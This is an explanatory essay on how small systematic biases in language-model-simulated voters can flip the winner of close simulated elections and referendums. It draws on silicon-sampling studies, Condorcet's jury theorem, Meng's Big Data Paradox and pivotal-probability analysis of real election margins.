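# How small systematic bias reverses the outcome of close simulated majority votes

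## Simulated voters, vote shares and majority outcomes

A simulated vote is an election, referendum or poll in which a language model answers in place of people. A researcher gives the model a short description of one person, asks how that person would vote, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of other descriptions. The model prompted with one such description is a simulated voter. The researcher then counts the answers to see which option has a majority.

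Suppose the real electorate splits 51 to 49 for option A over option B, and the simulated vote splits 49 to 51. The simulation is a rather good estimate of public opinion, and many ordinary polls miss by more. But it produces the wrong decision, because B wins the simulated vote even though most voters want A.

An option's vote share is the percentage of votes it receives, and its true share is the percentage of real voters who chose it, or would choose it if all were asked. The margin is the winner's share minus the loser's. In a two-way vote, each point A loses goes to B, so the margin changes by two points. In the example, the share is off by two points and the margin by four, which turns a two-point lead for A into a two-point lead for B. An outcome flip occurs when the simulated or polled winner is not the true winner. Whether an error causes a flip depends on its direction and on how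 far the true share is from 50.

Random error varies independently between simulated voters or runs, and it averages out in large numbers. Shared bias, which many authors call systematic bias, pushes many simulated voters in the same direction, and adding more voters does not remove it. If most real voters prefer A but the model leans towards B just enough to put A's expected share at 49%, a larger simulation is more likely to pick the wrong winner. With 1,000 independently drawn simulated voters, A still comes out ahead by chance in about one run in four. With 10,000 this happens in about two runs in a hundred, and with 100,000 practically never.

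### How researchers build a simulated vote

A simulated vote starts with profiles that match the population it represents. The easiest way to get these is from a survey. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, used the characteristics of 1,500 American adults from a poll by Verasight, the firm that published his report. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in how simulated respondents compare with real ones. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, drew 640 fictional Korean citizens from an existing collection of personas, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region.

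Morris then put each profile into a prompt. He instructed the model to act as a substitute for a human respondent and described that person in four sentences, for example as a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree who is a moderate and votes independent. He added the question and the permitted answers in random order, and asked for only the text of the most likely answer.

A model simulating a voter can return either a choice or a probability. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, asked for each person's vote up to five times and kept the majority answer, because each voter casts one ballot. The alternative is to average each person's probability of voting for A over the whole electorate. The two methods can give very different results. If 100 identical voters each have a 52 percent probability of choosing A, averaging gives A 52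 votes, while counting each voter's more likely choice gives A all 100. In practice the gap is small, because current models usually give the same answer each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the simulated respondents in that study, and the two methods never differed by more than 1.5 points for any group. This consistency also means that repeated runs remove little error, because a model that gets a voter wrong once nearly always does so again.

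On a question about local zoning rules, 29 percent of Morris's human respondents said they did not know, while none of the simulated respondents gave that answer. To calculate a two-way share from such data, an analyst has to either drop the undecided people or assign them to a side, and in a close vote that choice alone can change the result.

The next step is to weight the simulated votes so that each group counts in proportion to its share of voters. If people over 60 make up 30 percent of voters but only 20 percent of the profiles, each of their simulated votes counts one and a half times. The weighted votes for A, divided by the weighted total, give A's simulated share, and under majority rule A wins if that share exceeds 50 percent. Weighting corrects the mix of groups but not the model's errors in predicting how people within a group vote.

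### Silicon sampling

The method's best-known early test is by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who tried it on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They named it silicon sampling, and their reasoning fits in one line:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote, B is a backstory (the description of a person), and the sum runs over all backstories. A model trained on internet text has a skewed mix of backstories, P(B), because the people who write online are not representative of the electorate. Argyle and colleagues replaced that mix with the backstories of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. The model still supplies the other factor, P(V | B), which is the chance that a person with a given backstory votes a given way. They write that the method works as long as the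 model gets this factor right, and where the model gets it wrong, the simulated voters can share a bias.

Each respondent's first-person backstory drew on up to ten items, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. It ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for that year, and the language model assigned probabilities to the Republican and Democratic candidates' names as completions. A Republican probability above 0.50 counted as a Republican vote. The respondents' own reported votes served as the human reference sample.

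| Election | Simulated Republican share (%) | Republican share in ANES (%) | Error in share (points) | Simulated votes that match the respondent's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1 | 40.4 | −1.3 | 85 |
| 2016 | 43.2 | 47.7 | −4.5 | 87 |
| 2020 | 47.2 | 41.2 | +6.0 | 89 |

Argyle and colleagues describe the bias as mild. That seems fair for their purpose, which was mostly to learn whether GPT-3 reproduces the way votes vary with religion, race or ideology. The simulated winner also matched the survey's winner each time. But the Democratic candidate led comfortably among these respondents, by almost 18 points in 2020, so a six-point error in vote share was too small to change the winner. In a race that is truly 51 to 49, the same error against the leader gives 45 to 55.

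The direction of the error also changed. GPT-3 underestimated the Republican vote share in 2012 and 2016 and overestimated it in 2020. A researcher who corrected the 2020 estimate by adding the 4.5 points missing in 2016 would have put Donald Trump at 51.7 percent, reversing an outcome that the uncorrected simulation got right. GPT-3 is long obsolete and its particular errors are little guide to those of current models, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

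### Individual votes, shares and winners

A simulation can try to predict each person's vote, the population's vote shares or the winner, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Individual accuracy is the percentage of simulated voters who vote the same way as the real person they represent. In the table, it rises from 85 to 89 percent, while the error in the vote share grows from 1.3 to 6 percentage points.

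The error in a simulated vote share depends on whether the wrong votes cancel out. If 15 of every 100 simulated votes are wrong but the errors favour each candidate equally, the share is exact. If only 10 are wrong but 8 of them favour the same candidate, the share is off by six points. Average accuracy also doesn't show which voters the model gets wrong. For 2020, Argyle and colleagues' simulation matched the votes of 97 percent of strong partisans, whose party was stated in the backstory given to the model, but only 53 percent of independents, barely better than a coin toss.

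A simulation can also get the winner wrong on the question where its vote share is most accurate. Jang and colleagues put eight policy questions, each with two opposing positions, to personas running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and compared the answers with national surveys. One question was whether environmental policy should rely on stronger penalties and enforcement or put voluntary efforts first. Forty-three percent of the simulated citizens chose penalties, compared with 54 percent of survey respondents. This 11-point error was the smallest of the eight, but it reversed the majority. On a housing question, the simulation was off by 45 points, at 98 percent against 53, and still had the right majority. The comparison is loose, since these are attitude surveys rather than votes and some of the original questions offered more than two answers. Still, it shows that the size of an error is a poor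 guide to whether the simulated winner is right unless we also know how close the true share is to 50 percent.

Counting correct winners can also make a biased model look accurate. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of voters with Jev, a model that returns a decision directly instead of composing text. The simulation got most state-level outcomes right, but its vote-share errors were substantially larger than those of strong text-generating models and consistently leaned in one direction. When most states are safe for one party or the other, a model can call most of them correctly even with a bias large enough to reverse the close ones.

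### What people use simulated votes for

Election forecasting is the most obvious use of simulated voters, and companies already offer it. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes Aaru, a New York start-up valued at a billion dollars, which predicts turnout and election results from simulated people. Aaru claims in its publicity that campaigns use its technology to choose candidates. Another company, Prime Radiant, told Key that it was preparing a tool for a British mayoral election that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. In a close race, an error of a few points in the overall vote share can make a forecast wrong about the winner, but canvassers can still use the model if it predicts fairly well what concerns the people on a given street.

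Campaigns also question simulated focus groups before settling on a message or position. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab sets out rules for when a party may do this. He would allow it for internal brainstorming, where a mistake does little harm and the party can reverse it, but not for decisions such as whether to enter an alliance. His rules depend on the stakes and on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. He does not include the closeness of the vote, though it would seem to matter just as much whenever the focus group chooses between two options.

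Simulated voters are also used to stand in for people who do not vote or whom pollsters cannot reach. Qi and colleagues list this among current applications, but their own test excludes respondents who did not vote, so it does not show whether the simulation is as accurate for nonvoters as for voters.

The most ambitious proposal concerns AI systems themselves. Developers have to decide how a chatbot should answer on abortion, say, or whether it should refuse a racist joke, and reasonable people disagree about such things even when they have the same facts. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, suggested that simulated citizens could help to answer these questions. Jan Leike was then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and he put the idea forward as his own view rather than the company's. His plan has four steps:

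1. Collect questions on which a chatbot's answer depends on values.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with the help of an AI assistant, and record the discussions.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions.
4. For a new question, run a discussion among simulated participants with different backgrounds and combine their views into one answer.

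Simulated discussion is attractive because it is much cheaper. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative panel of real citizens would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while one dollar would buy a simulated discussion that would take people tens of hours. Developers face millions of value questions, and no one can convene a panel for each. For the last step, he considered debate until the participants reach a compromise, an ordinary vote, and quadratic voting, which gives more weight to people who care strongly about an issue. An ordinary vote has the 51 to 49 problem.

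Debate before the vote may not help. When Jang and colleagues had simulated citizens debate in groups of six, most groups that began evenly split ended with a clear majority. On five of seven questions, the public's actual share fell outside the range of the groups' final shares.

Leike did not want to replace democratic institutions. He wrote that people should always take part in important decisions, and he warned against relying too heavily on the simulation for them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further and argues that language models cannot, even in principle, perform some functions of democracy, an objection that would apply even if every simulated majority were correct.

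The uses also differ in whether anyone would notice a reversed outcome. An election forecast can soon be checked against the real count, but nobody counts how nonvoters would have voted or holds a referendum on how a chatbot should discuss abortion. Leike preferred to measure success by agreement with a real panel's decision, and he wanted developers to keep checking a portion of the simulated results against real people. He acknowledged that this is also the most expensive measure, because each check requires the panel that the simulation was supposed to replace.

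## When an error in the vote share changes the winner

In a vote between two options, a bias changes the winner when it lowers the true winner's share by more than half the true margin. Half the margin is the distance from the winner's share to 50 percent. For example, an option with a true share of 53 percent leads by six points, so it loses the simulated vote if the simulation understates its share by more than three points.

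In symbols, let p be A's true share in percent and β the bias, meaning A's simulated share minus its true share. If A is the true winner, the outcome flips when

p + β < 50, or equivalently −β > (2p − 100) / 2

where 2p − 100 is the true margin. A 51 to 49 vote flips with any bias against A of more than one point, while a 60 to 40 vote takes more than ten.

Whether a bias changes the winner depends on its direction as well as its size. Yoon Suk Yeol won South Korea's 2022 presidential election by 0.73 points, so moving 0.4 points of vote share from him to his rival would have reversed the result. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, simulated that election with 5,000 voters whose profiles came from census records, and Yoon led by 4.7 points. The error in the margin was more than five times the actual margin, but the simulated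 winner was still correct because the error favoured Yoon.

With more than two options, a point that the leader loses may not go to the runner-up. The winner then changes when the simulation understates the leader's margin over some rival by more than that margin. In South Korea's 2024 parliamentary election, the Democratic Party beat the conservatives by 5.5 points, but in Kang's simulation it lost to them by 3. The average error in the parties' shares was 4.4 points. The average error was larger for the 2025 presidential election, at 7.1 points, but the simulation still picked the right winner.

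### From wrong votes to a wrong share

We can calculate the bias from the individual errors. Suppose the model gives the wrong vote for a fraction a of A's real voters and a fraction b of B's. A's simulated votes are the A voters whom the model gets right plus the B voters whom it gets wrong:

simulated share of A = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Here p is a fraction, so 51 percent is 0.51. Subtracting p leaves the bias, (1 − p)b − pa, which is the share of votes A wrongly gains minus the share it wrongly loses. The table applies this formula to 10,000 voters who truly split 51 to 49.

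| | Unequal error rates | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A's 5,100 voters whom the model gives to B | 867 (17%) | 765 (15%) |
| B's 4,900 voters whom the model gives to A | 637 (13%) | 735 (15%) |
| Individual accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| A's simulated share | 48.7% | 50.7% |
| Simulated winner | B | A |

In the first simulation, A loses 230 more votes than it gains, but any net loss of more than 100 would have changed the winner. With 1,500 wrong votes, this happens when more than 800 come from A's side and fewer than 700 from B's. At that threshold, the error rates are 15.7 and 14.3 percent, and a validation sample of a few hundred people is far too small to detect the difference.

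Accuracy on individual votes guarantees the right winner only if that winner would still lead when every simulation error favors the other side. A simulation that gets 85 percent of individual votes right can misstate the vote share by up to 15 points, so the right winner is guaranteed only when the true split is wider than 65 to 35. For a 51 to 49 vote, the guarantee requires accuracy above 99 percent.

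In practice, most wrong votes cancel out. When Qi and colleagues simulated American voters with Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 17 percent of the votes for 2016 were wrong, but the vote share was off by only 0.1 points. For 2020, about 15 percent were wrong and the share was off by 3.1 points, so roughly nine in every hundred votes were wrong in one direction and six in the other. With Llama 3.1, a smaller model, choosing the more accurate of two prompts would have meant choosing the one with the larger bias. Rewriting the prompt lowered accuracy for the 2012 election from 78.6 to 75.7 percent but cut the error in the share from 8.3 to 1.9 points.

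If the model gets both sides' voters wrong at the same rate e, the formula for the simulated share simplifies to

simulated share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Equal error rates therefore shrink A's lead but don't reverse it, as long as e is below one half. With e at 15 percent, A keeps 70 percent of its lead, so a two-point margin becomes 1.4 points. With e at 40 percent, the margin falls to 0.4 points, and A still wins if the electorate is large enough for chance not to matter. In all these cases, the simulated share is biased against the true winner, but by less than half the true margin.

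Unequal error rates can change the winner of the same vote even when the model is 95 percent accurate. If the model assigns 8 percent of A's voters to B and 2 percent of B's voters to A, A's share falls from 51 percent to 47.9 percent.

There is no particular reason to expect a simulation to get both candidates' voters wrong at the same rate. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election by Duan and colleagues, liberal Republicans crossed over to Kamala Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats crossed over to Donald Trump. Some of that difference may be real, since the two groups need not be equally loyal to their parties. But Trump had won every state that the simulation got wrong, as we would expect if the model got his voters wrong more often than hers.

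### Errors that cancel between groups

We can also add up the bias group by group. If group g makes up a fraction w of the voters and A's simulated share in that group is off by β points, the total bias is a weighted sum:

total bias = Σ w(g) × β(g)

If a simulation is off by six points for a fifth of the voters and exact for everyone else, its total is off by 1.2 points, which is enough to flip a 51 to 49 vote. If the group were only a twentieth of the voters, the error within it would have to exceed 20 points to flip the same vote.

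Large group errors can also cancel. In Qi and colleagues' simulation for 2016, errors of about nine points in opposite directions for men and women produced an almost perfect total. Whether such errors cancel depends on the mix of voters. Suppose a simulation understates A's share by nine points among men and overstates it by nine among women. The errors cancel if each sex makes up half the electorate. If 60 percent of the voters are women, as they might be in a teachers' union, the simulation overstates A's total share by 1.8 points. The same model may therefore perform well on a national election and fail on a ballot with a different electorate.

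The sizes of the groups can be uncertain too, especially for groups defined by opinion. Kang had two sources for the share of moderates among Korean voters. In a survey that required respondents to place themselves on a five-point scale, the share was about 33 percent. In Gallup's polls, it was 48 percent if "don't know" answers count as moderate. If a simulation is off by ten points among moderates and exact elsewhere, its total bias is 3.3 points using the first share and 4.8 points using the second.

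### Counting each voter's likeliest choice

A simulation that counts each voter's likeliest choice can name the wrong winner even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose 40 percent of the voters are moderates who split 52 to 48 for A. The other 60 percent are partisans whose votes are easy to predict, and 45 percent of them vote for A. A's true share is

0.40 × 52 + 0.60 × 45 = 47.8 percent

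so A loses. But nothing in the moderates' profiles shows which of them belong to the 48 percent who prefer B. A is the likeliest choice for every moderate and receives all of their votes, which together with those of its partisans gives it 67 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 47.8 percent, as it should.

Counting each voter's most likely choice also magnifies small errors. If the model gives moderates a 49 percent chance of choosing A instead of 52 percent, A's share falls by 1.2 points when the probabilities are averaged. It falls from 67 percent to 27 when most likely choices are counted, because every moderate is now counted against A.

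Averaging also has a weakness, because it passes on any error in the probabilities. Suppose 51 percent of voters are certain to vote for A and 49 percent are certain to vote for B. A model that gives A's voters a 90 percent chance of choosing A, and B's voters a 5 percent chance, puts A at about 48 percent on average, even though its most likely choice is right for every voter. Using the most likely choice works well when the profile almost determines the vote. Averaging seems clearly safer when many voters are almost equally likely to choose A or B, and such voters often decide close votes.

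Qi and colleagues prove that if a researcher averages several runs of a simulation, the error in the resulting vote share can't exceed the average error of the single runs, because that share is the mean of the runs' shares. The same holds for an average over several models. It may not hold if the researcher instead takes each voter's majority answer across the runs. In their tests, the majority answer did worse than the average run for 16 of 46 groups, but worse than the worst run for only one.

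The guarantee does little good if all the runs make the same error. A model that answers A for every moderate in every run gives A 67 percent under either method. When Qi and colleagues described voters to Claude Sonnet 4.6 by gender alone, it returned the same candidate in all 20 repetitions for each gender, so the average of those runs was no closer to a real probability than a single run. To get a figure such as 52 percent, a researcher has to ask the model for it or read it from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, and that figure may still be inaccurate.

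Kang's early tests may show the same problem. With a plain prompt, 97 percent of the simulated moderates voted for progressive candidates. If moderates are 48 percent of the electorate and the partisans on each side are 26 percent, progressives would get about 73 percent of the vote. Kang notes that conservatives could never win an election simulated this way. Kang is probably right to attribute the result to political bias in the model, but even a slight lean would produce much the same total if nearly every simulated moderate voted in line with it.

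### More simulated voters

If n simulated voters are independent draws and A's expected share is close to 50 percent, the random error in A's simulated share has a standard deviation of about 50/√n percentage points. This is 1.6 points for 1,000 voters, 0.5 for 10,000 and 0.05 for a million. If the bias has lowered A's expected share from 51 percent to 49, A wins only when random error adds more than a point. With a million voters, that would take an error of more than 20 standard deviations.

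The next table compares this biased simulation with an exact one and with the earlier case of equal error rates. A's true vote share is 51 percent in all three, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Simulated voters | Chance of naming A, no bias (expected share 51%) | Chance of naming A, equal error rates of 15% (50.7%) | Chance of naming A, two-point bias against A (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 56% | 42% |
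| 1,000 | 74% | 67% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 92% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 0% |

With equal error rates, the simulation needs about twice as many voters to make up for the errors. The simulation with the two-point bias is most likely to pick the right winner when it has very few voters, because its result is then close to a coin toss.

A larger simulation also looks more trustworthy. With 10,000 simulated voters, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around a share of 49 percent runs from 48.0 to just under 50.0. That range excludes the true share, and the true winner loses at every value in it. The interval measures how much the result would vary if the researcher drew new simulated voters from the same model, so it doesn't account for any bias in the model, which is the same in each draw.

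For the 2025 presidential election, Kang resampled the 5,000 simulated voters 1,000 times and obtained an interval of 59.9 to 62.7 percent for Lee Jae-myung, who actually received 49.4 percent. Part of the gap arose because the simulation left out a third candidate, who won about 8 percent of the vote. But even among votes for Lee and his main rival alone, Lee had 54.5 percent, still more than five points below the interval.

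### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters choose independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct option, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority. The probability approaches certainty as the group grows. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, discusses some critics' objection that political choices have no correct answer. A simulated vote avoids this objection because its correct answer is whatever the real majority wants.

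The theorem describes the unbiased column of the table, where each simulated voter has a 51 percent chance of choosing A. In the biased column that chance is 49 percent, so by the same mathematics a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

Condorcet's independence premise fails when something influences many voters at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security video. Every juror sees the same video, so adding jurors doesn't protect against the mistake. Similarly, simulated voters share a model and a prompt, which can mislead them all in the same way.

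In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's premises. If we consider only the case with the misleading video, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Across trials in general, jurors are usually right, but their errors tend to occur in the same trials. The same problem arises with simulated votes. When one model answers one question from one prompt, the simulated votes can be independent draws, but each may have a less than even chance of matching the real majority. Over many questions that chance may be better than even, but the votes then tend to be right or wrong together.

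Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a weaker theorem that allows for this. Its main premise is that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as circumstances that are misleading to the same degree. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty. Suppose that a simulated voter has a 52 percent chance of choosing the real majority's option on 60 percent of close questions, and a 48 percent chance on the other 40 percent. A single simulated voter is right 50.4 percent of the time. A thousand produce the right majority about 58 percent of the time and ten thousand about 60 percent, and adding more gains practically nothing. The limit is the fraction of questions on which the bias does not reverse the majority.

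In a variant by Boland, which Dietrich and Spiekermann also describe, each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being correct. A large group can overrule a leader who is wrong only if the probability of following is below 1 − 1/(2p), which is just under 2 percent when p is 51 percent. If we treat the model's default answer as the leader, a 51 to 49 vote flips once about one in fifty simulated voters gives that answer regardless of the profile.

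### How many real respondents a simulation is worth

Survey researchers face a related problem when they use very large samples of people who chose to take part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is always the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of what the survey measures, about 50 points for a vote near 50 percent. The correlation between being in the sample and voting for A is ρ, which is close to zero in a random sample. If A's supporters are less willing to respond, ρ is negative and the survey underestimates A's share.

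From a large survey before the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters. Even a correlation this small produces an error of 2.5 points in a sample of 1 percent of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people. A random sample of about 400 people has the same mean squared error. The conventional confidence interval for the large sample extends less than 0.1 points to either side, so it has practically no chance of containing the true share. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

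The pattern recurred in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found a correlation of about −0.003 for Trump in a poll from that year, after correcting for who actually voted. With the same 1 percent sample, that correlation would still reduce 2.3 million respondents to the equivalent of about 1,100.

The analogy with simulated voters is limited because Meng's formula deals with who gets into the sample and assumes that the recorded answers are true. *Big data, big problems* (2021) makes this criticism in a dispute over surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, arguing that the correlation does not account for survey errors other than biased sampling. A simulated electorate can have exactly the right mix of profiles and still be wrong about how those people vote. The error in Meng's formula disappears once the sample includes the whole population. This bias is harder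 to remove in that respect, because simulating every voter in the country would leave the model's errors about them in place.

In a close vote, a very large simulation with a bias of β points of vote share has the same typical error as a random poll of about 2,500/β² people. With a two-point bias, the simulation is no more accurate than a poll of 625 people, however many voters it simulates. An error of six points, like GPT-3's for 2020, reduces that number to about 70.

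Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimated a similar number for eight language models. For 385 opinion questions with known human answers, they calculated confidence intervals from larger and larger sets of simulated answers. The intervals from small sets were so wide that they nearly always contained the human average. As the sets grew, the intervals narrowed around the model's own average and began to miss the human one. The researchers found the largest set size at which misses were still rare, adjusted it because they had deliberately widened the intervals, and used the result as the number of people the model was worth. The highest estimate was about 58, for GPT-4o. On school mathematics questions, all eight models were worth about 20 students or fewer.

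These models are no longer current, and the opinion questions used graded answers instead of a choice between two options, so the figure of 58 does not apply directly to a simulated election today. It still gives an idea of how hard close votes are to call, since a random poll of 58 people would name the right winner of a 51 to 49 vote only about 56 percent of the time.

Even this comparison can overstate how well the simulation identifies the winner. In a 51 to 49 vote for A, a random poll of 625 people would correctly show A ahead about 69 percent of the time, and a second poll could correct the first because its error would be independent. A very large simulation with a two-point bias against A has the same typical error in the vote share, but it would show B ahead every time.

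## The probability that a bias is decisive

Whether a bias changes the winner depends on the true vote share, which nobody knows before the real vote. The chance of a flipped outcome is therefore the chance that the true share falls in the narrow range where a bias of that size reverses the result. Political scientists have studied almost the same problem for decades to estimate how likely one person's vote is to decide an election.

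### From one vote to a block of votes

Pivotal probability is the probability that changing one vote, or a block of votes, changes the winner. For a single voter, *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines it as the probability that A wins if the voter votes for A, minus the probability that A wins if the voter votes for B, with all other votes unchanged.

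A switched vote changes the winner only if the other voters are evenly split. How likely that is depends on the probability density of A's share at 50 percent, written f(50). This is the chance that the share lands in a narrow interval around 50 percent, divided by the width of the interval. If a share between 49.5 and 50.5 percent has a probability of 8 percent, f(50) is about 0.08 per point. Among n voters, one switched vote moves the share by 100/n points, so

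pivotal probability of one vote ≈ f(50) × 100/n

With a million voters and a density of 0.08, that is 8 in a million, or one in 125,000.

If m voters switch from A to B one after another, the winner can change at only one of these switches, so the probability that the whole block changes the winner is the sum of the probabilities for each switch. When the block is a small part of the electorate, these probabilities are all about the same, and their sum is about m times the pivotal probability of one vote. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, apply the same rule to campaigns and add that converting N voters has about twice the effect of getting N extra supporters to the polls, since each conversion also takes a vote away from the other side.

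A shared bias against A has the same effect on the simulated count as a block of A's voters switching to B. The size of the block is A's net loss of votes. A bias of b points is a block of b × n/100 votes, and when we multiply this by the pivotal probability of one vote, the number of voters cancels:

probability of an outcome flip ≈ b × f(50)

A bias of b percentage points against A reverses the outcome when A's true share is between 50 and 50 + b percent. The probability of this is roughly b times the probability density of A's true share near 50 percent.

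Suppose A's true share follows a normal distribution around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. The density at 50 percent is then 0.399/5, or about 0.08 per point, and multiplying it by a two-point bias gives a probability of about 16 percent that the bias flips the outcome. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the density is about 0.2 and the same calculation gives 40 percent. That is too high, because the density at 52 percent is well below its peak. The exact probability, which is the area under the curve between 50 and 52 percent, is 34 percent.

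| Standard deviation of the true share | Flip probability, bias of 1 point | Bias of 2 points | Bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19% (approximation: 20%) | 34% (40%) | 49% (100%) |
| 5 points | 8% (8%) | 16% (16%) | 34% (40%) |
| 10 points | 4% (4%) | 8% (8%) | 19% (20%) |

The exact probability stays below 50 percent no matter how large the bias is, because A truly loses half of these contests and a bias against A can flip only the ones that A wins.

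The standard deviation depends partly on what we know beforehand. If good polls show an even race, we can rule out a landslide, so the distribution narrows and its peak near 50 percent rises. According to the 1998 paper, better information likewise makes a tie less likely in most states but more likely in an evenly divided one. Gelman and colleagues also found it hard to imagine forecasting any real election with a standard error below 2 points. If they are right, and the uncertainty is roughly normal, the probability that a two-point bias flips the outcome is at most 38 percent, reached when the forecast puts A at 51 percent.

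### Coin-flip voters and real elections

The traditional way to calculate pivotal probability is to assume that every voter tosses a coin. A's share then has a standard deviation of 50/√n points, and one vote decides the result with probability √(2/(πn)). For a million voters this is about one in 1,250, a hundred times the figure above. The probability is higher because a million coin tosses almost always end in a near tie, with margins of around 0.1 points.

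A small block of votes can often decide an election in which all other votes are coin flips. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) gives the probability that a block of m votes out of n is decisive as 2Φ(m/√(n − m)) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. By this formula, 1,000 votes out of a million would decide the result 68 percent of the time. If the true vote share instead has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the same 1,000 votes decide it less than one percent of the time. Gelman used coin flips to study committees and legislatures and noted that they are a poor model of large electorates.

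Under the coin-flip model, elections get closer in percentage terms as the electorate grows. The density f(50) increases with √n, so the pivotal probability of one vote falls only as 1/√n. If percentage margins do not depend on the size of the electorate, f(50) is constant and the probability falls as 1/n. In simulated votes, the same two-point bias would therefore be far more likely to reverse the result of a national election than a village one under the coin-flip model, but equally likely in both if the density is constant.

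Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model on state results from the US presidential elections of 1960 to 2000. They plotted the margin in each state against the number of voters and looked for the best-fitting curve of the form

margin = c × n^α

Coin-flip voting implies an α of −0.5, while an α of 0 would mean that elections are no closer in large states than in small ones. The best fit was −0.16. A curve with α fixed at −0.5 fitted badly, because it requires either landslides in all the small states or extremely close results in all the large ones. A smooth curve fitted without assuming a formula was almost flat.

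They then repeated the analysis for both chambers of American state legislatures, the US House from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998, leaving out contests in which the loser received less than 10 percent. In each case α was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Across all the data, α appears to be about −0.1, so the pivotal probability of one vote falls roughly as n^−0.9, much closer to 1/n than to 1/√n. With this exponent, an electorate a hundred times larger has margins about 37 percent smaller, and a given bias is about 1.6 times as likely to flip the outcome. If votes were coin flips, it would be ten times as likely, at least for small biases.

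To see why the coin-flip model fails, the researchers shifted the presidential vote in all 435 congressional districts for each year to make the national average 50 percent. They then randomly grouped the districts into artificial states of realistic size. After this, α was −0.494, almost exactly the coin-flip value. These steps had removed national, regional and state swings, so those swings must be what stops voters' differences from averaging out. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but it is hardly more predictable. A recession or a scandal moves millions of Californians in the same direction, much as a shared bias moves simulated voters.

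Very small electorates may be an exception. *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (Devauchelle, Szymczak and Nowakowski, 2024) covers 168 national two-candidate elections held in 31 countries since 1990. Countries with fewer than about a million voters tended to have large margins, and below 300,000 voters the most common margin was around 45 points. To explain this, the three physicists propose a model in which people agree with their neighbours but react against whoever leads in the national polls. The explanation is speculative, and the smallest electorates come from only a few countries, such as Iceland and Cape Verde. If the pattern is real, a simulation of a very small country can tolerate more bias.

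Other evidence suggests that margins follow a similar distribution in very different places. Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024), in *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, divided each margin by turnout and then by the average. The resulting distribution had nearly the same shape in 32 of 34 countries. The exceptions were Ethiopia and Belarus, where other investigators had already questioned the fairness of the elections. *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics* (2025) reports the same shape for Indian elections at four scales. Because of the division by the average, these results do not show that margins are equally large at every scale. They do give a handy rule, though. In the formula that Pal and his co-authors derive, the density at a margin of zero is almost exactly one divided by the average margin. If a small bias moves votes between the top two candidates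 and is equally likely to help either, its chance of flipping the outcome is then about

bias in share / average margin

so a two-point bias flips about a tenth of contests if the average margin is 20 points.

### What actual margins imply

The block formula requires the density to be fairly flat near a tie, which can be tested with US House elections. In 1998 Gelman and colleagues counted 20,597 of these elections between 1900 and 1992. Six had margins of fewer than 10 votes, 49 of fewer than 100, 293 of fewer than 500 and 585 of fewer than 1,000. About a hundred times as many elections had margins under 1,000 votes as under 10, as expected if the density is nearly constant in that range.

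For larger biases we can use vote shares. In the same authors' data on US presidential elections from 1948 to 1988, 18 percent of state results were between 48 and 52 percent. A two-point bias towards one party can flip only those that the other party won, which are about half of them, or 9 percent of all state results. This is well below the 16 percent in the worked example, because many states are safe for one party.

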